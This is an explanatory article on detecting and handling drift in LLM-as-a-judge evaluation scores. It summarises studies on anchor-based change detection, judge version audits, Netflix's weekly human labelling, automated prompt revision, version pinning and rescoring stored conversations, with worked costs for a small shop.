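Li tested the rule on streams of 1,200 items with a change at item 300, repeating each test 60 times. The items came from HelpSteer2, a dataset of assistant answers, and TL;DR, a dataset of summaries, with the same settings for both. One judge change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07. Another kept the same model but used a stricter prompt, which told it to choose the lower score when torn between two. This lowered most averages by 0.04 to 0.15 for the answers and by 0.10 to 0.23 for the summaries. A third change artificially lowered scores by 0.25.

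| Test | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| New version detected, 200 anchors | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| New version detected, 50 anchors rated a quarter as often | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge, W = 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt attributed to the judge, W = 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Artificial shift blamed on the system, 200 anchors | 0 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
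| Artificial shift blamed on the system, 50 anchors rated a quarter as often | 48 of 60 | 58 of 60 |
| Real decline attributed to the system | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| False alarm when nothing changed | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

The paper's abstract gives 240 of 240 for the stricter prompt on TL;DR, but its results table has only 120 runs. In 60 of them only the judge changed, and in the other 60 the system also got worse. "Judge" counts as the correct verdict in the second group too, because a changed judge's ratings aren't reliable evidence of a decline. The 110 of 120 therefore measures how often the rule avoided blaming the system alone. A team that gets this verdict still has to check the system after dealing with the judge.

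The version change tests detection more than attribution. The new judge was more lenient, and the main monitor detects only falling scores, so the new judge was unlikely to be mistaken for a changed system, as Li points out. The median delay was about 500 items, which the shop would handle in just over an hour. Rating an anchor after every fifth conversation would cost the shop about $3 a day.

The anchor check failed when there were too few anchors, because their alarm sounded about 300 items after the main one, far outside the window of 50. Making the main monitor more sensitive can cause the same problem. When Li raised the share of HelpSteer2 items that the strong judge rated from 10% to 30%, the share of judge changes blamed on the system rose from 7% to 33%. An operator who makes this kind of change therefore needs to rate anchors more often or widen the window.

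Li also applied a rolling-window z-test to the anchor ratings, repeating it at the 5% level after every rating. The paper calls this the industry default. The test raised false alarms on 75% of unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of unchanged TL;DR streams, compared with 3% for the e-processes. A properly calibrated method related to CUSUM had few false alarms, but it detected the new version in only 8% of HelpSteer2 runs and 40% of TL;DR runs.

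A monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild decline in creative writing. Monitoring each topic separately missed the decline in 98% of runs when the strong judge rated 10% of items, 50% when it rated 20%, and about 28% when it rated 30%. The anchor e-processes also pool topics, so they might not detect a judge that became stricter only about creative writing. Li accepted this because splitting 200 anchors among six topics would leave few for each.

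These results come from a single-author preprint that used constructed streams, in which every change was abrupt and there were no daily cycles or outages. The anchors also came from the same datasets as the monitored items, whereas in a real deployment the traffic changes over time while the anchors stay fixed.

### A changed judge with the same average

A judge can also change in ways that its average gap from human scores doesn't reveal. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. They used 48 proposals as anchors, many chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed, and checked the results on 220 to 300 others. The shifts below are in standard deviations of the scores.

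| New version | Shift on the anchors | Shift on the other proposals | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 59% |

The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the other proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific justification for each one, so reading a few of them would not have revealed the problem. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation in the scores. The same model did not have this problem on code reviews.

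Gemma's average shift was small, but it combined two large shifts in opposite directions. The new version was 0.80 stricter on the weakest third of proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third. Adding a constant to its scores would make one of these errors worse.

Some of the turnover in the top 30% is noise, since the same version ranks proposals differently on a second run. Zhang and Yang estimate that the version change added 12 percentage points to the turnover for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

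They propose an audit of about 200 calls before a new judge goes into use, with three questions in this order:

1. Does one score account for more than half of all ratings, or does the judge barely separate good items from bad ones? If so, don't use it.
2. Has the ranking changed more than it does between two runs of the same version? If so, rescore the stored items or keep the old judge.
3. Do more than 10% of items cross the threshold for a decision? If so, adjust the new scores using the anchors.

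The researchers set these cut-offs after seeing some of their data, then froze them and tried the audit on two further pairs of judges. For the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the audit recommended an adjustment. The anchors correctly showed that the new judge was stricter, but they understated the shift, which was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the other proposals. Of those other proposals, 33% crossed the threshold, and the adjustment reduced this to 19%. For Gemma, the anchors had overstated the shift. Hand-picked anchors are useful for checking whether a judge can tell good from bad, but a random sample of past traffic gives a better estimate of how far the scores on the dashboard will move.

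### New cases and old labels

Even a large random anchor set contains only the kinds of cases that existed when the operator drew it. If the shop drew its anchors before it sold gift subscriptions, they can't show that the judge accepts wrong answers about cancelling a gift subscription. If 5% of conversations concern these subscriptions and the judge scores them 0.4 too high, the overall mean will be 0.02 too high, but the anchor scores won't change.

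*LLJ Cards* (2026), a set of reporting guidelines, says that users of judge models often treat a judge as validated by earlier studies and apply it to new tasks without checking it again.

Frozen labels can also become wrong. Suppose an anchor's answer correctly promised 30 days for returns. After the shop pastes its new 14-day policy into the judge's prompt, the judge will mark that answer down and set off the anchor alarm. The alarm is right in the sense that the scorer has changed, since the prompt is part of it, but the judge is working correctly. The shop can avoid this by storing each anchor with the policy that applied at the time. If the shop's idea of a good answer has changed, people have to relabel the anchors, as Li recommends doing periodically.

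### Fresh labels every week

Netflix gets new human labels every week. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that checks short texts telling viewers why they might like a title. If a text fails, the system sends it back to the model that wrote it, along with the judge's reason, and drops it if it still fails after three revisions. In a five-week test, the judge assessed hundreds of thousands of texts a week.

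Each week, people label about 300 texts. The sample includes texts that passed at once, passed after revision or were dropped, and it favours newer titles, where the judge is most likely to meet unfamiliar cases. At least three people rate each text, and their majority verdict counts as correct. The company then measures how well the judge and each person agree with that verdict. The judge must score at least

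mean of the raters − 2 × standard deviation of the raters.

It has to meet this standard on the whole sample and separately on new titles.

Suppose the measure is the share of bad texts that a rater rejects. If three raters score 0.90, 0.92 and 0.94, the judge must score at least 0.88. If they score 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00, it needs only 0.71. The rule allows for weeks that people also find difficult, but with only three raters, one careless rater can lower the threshold a lot. Each rater's own vote also counts towards the majority, which makes the raters look somewhat better than they are and so raises the threshold.

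The judge met the standard in all five weeks, so Netflix never had to retune it. This is encouraging, but five weeks is a short time, and the paper doesn't report the margins. The retuning procedure also remains untested in live use. If retuning becomes necessary, a person will review the new rubric before it goes live, and Netflix will keep the old one in case it has to go back.

Reading the samples also revealed problems that didn't show up in the agreement figures. Some texts met every required criterion but were confusing. Others compared two stand-up specials that shared the same tags but came from very different cultural contexts. When a problem like this recurs, experts rewrite the guidelines for both the raters and the judge.

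A lasting fall in the share of first drafts that pass can mean that the writing model has got worse or that the judge has become stricter. Kong and colleagues attribute it to the writing model, but that inference is safe only while the weekly labels show that the judge is stable.

Having three raters each label 300 conversations would take the shop 30 hours a week. One person labelling 100 would need a little over three hours and could estimate the judge's average error with a standard error of 0.02. A random 100 would include only about five conversations about subscriptions, so whenever the shop launches a product, it should label extra conversations about it. Embedding distances can help find other new cases by identifying the conversations least like any anchor.

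### Rewriting the judge's prompt

Once labels show that the judge is wrong about new cases, the operator can try to correct it. In *PromptOps*, Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) tested ways to do this automatically. They define judge drift as a loss of agreement with people that can occur even if the judge stays the same.

The study used FairBotBench, a set of 600 German and English shopping conversations that people had rated from 1 to 5. Each test stream had 500 turns, and the mix of good and bad answers changed abruptly after item 214. Either a stronger model revised the judge's instructions or rubric, or a search program chose example ratings to include in the prompt. These revisions followed a fixed schedule, after items 20, 50, 95, 163, 265 and 417.

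The table gives the median error, in rating points, of GPT-5.4-nano as the judge. The figures in brackets compare this error with the error under the original prompt. "Low-First" and "Split" are two of the three kinds of stream.

| Method and stream | Before the change | Just after it | After the revision at 265 | After the revision at 417 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions and examples, Low-First | 0.41 (51% better) | 0.49 (21% better) | 0.51 (26% better) | 0.51 (27% better) |
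| New rubric, Low-First | 0.37 (58% better) | 0.66 (12% worse) | 0.69 (11% better) | 0.52 (25% better) |
| New rubric, Split | 0.36 (55% better) | 1.10 (78% worse) | 1.33 (106% worse) | 0.44 (36% better) |

Before the change, the revised rubric was the most accurate of the three. But after the change, it did so badly on the Split streams that the shop would have done better over all 500 items by keeping the original prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues suggest that the rubric had become too specialized to the earlier cases, though their experiments don't prove it.

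The choice of test data probably made things worse. At each revision, the program normally proposed new prompts using the items since the last revision and chose among them using the batch before that. At item 265, that earlier batch entirely predated the change, so the program was selecting prompts for a kind of traffic that no longer existed. By item 417, about half of the batch came from after the change, and the error fell sharply. An operator who knows roughly when the traffic changed would do better to choose among prompts using only later items.

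Revising the rubric when errors rise can work better than revising it on a schedule. On the Low-First streams, rewriting the rubric whenever the average error over the latest 20 items reached 0.4 cut the overall error from 0.53 to 0.47. With a window of 50 items and a threshold of 0.6, the overall error was 0.56. Each result is the median of only three runs.

In these experiments, a human rating was available immediately for every item. At 100 labels a week, the shop would need five weeks to collect 500, and its staff would sometimes disagree on ratings. It would also have to keep some labels out of the revision to check whether the new prompt is better.

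Revising the scoring prompt also creates a new scorer. After six revisions, a set of 500 items can contain scores from seven different versions, and a higher score after one of those revisions doesn't necessarily mean the assistant improved. The shop should therefore rescore old conversations after each revision, as it would after a provider's update.

### Pinned versions and parallel runs

Many providers let customers request a specific version of a model, which is called pinning. Pinning prevents most unexpected changes, but some version names are aliases that a provider can redirect to another model. Even a fixed name is weaker evidence that the model is unchanged than a matching checksum of downloaded weights, which shows that the file is identical.

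Providers also withdraw old versions, so pinning a version only postpones the change. During his study of essay scoring, Sunkavalli lost access to one of the judges, Claude Sonnet 4, after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones.

Upgrading the judge can change scores substantially. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judges. The newer judge gave lower scores in three pairs and higher scores in two, with shifts of 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. Rescoring 20 stored essays detected each of the four largest shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the smallest took about 100 essays.

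He also tested a repair for the largest shift, which would have looked like a 133-point decline in students' writing. He compared each version of the judge with people's scores on 100 essays and corrected for the difference. This removed the false decline on average, and the remaining error was at most 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. The correction does not fix the judge's errors on individual essays.

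When the shop upgrades its judge, it can run both versions on the same live conversations for two weeks. Rating 1,000 conversations a day with the second judge costs about 22 dollars in total. The overlap shows how scores shift for each topic and at each score level, including topics too new to appear among the anchors. The shop should store the model version, prompt, rubric, policy and date with every score so it can tell which scores are comparable.

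### Rescoring stored text

If the overlap shows that the new judge ranks conversations differently, no formula can convert the old scores, and the shop has to rescore the texts. Rescoring a sample of 1,000 conversations a day from the last 90 days would cost about 140 dollars. The bigger obstacle may be that the shop has promised to delete the texts.

If a team keeps transcripts for only 30 days, it can rescore those with the new judge and shift all its older scores by the average difference. This assumes that the difference was the same in earlier months, which would be a bad assumption for a change like Gemma's. The errors also accumulate with each judge change. If each adjustment has an independent standard error of 0.01, the oldest scores have a standard error of 0.02 after four changes.

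Comparing every judge version with the same human-labelled anchors avoids this accumulation, so the shop has good reason to keep those 200 conversations even if it deletes the rest. It should get the customers' permission or remove their personal details. It has to make any edits before the judge first rates the anchors, since a later edit could change a score even if the judge hasn't changed.
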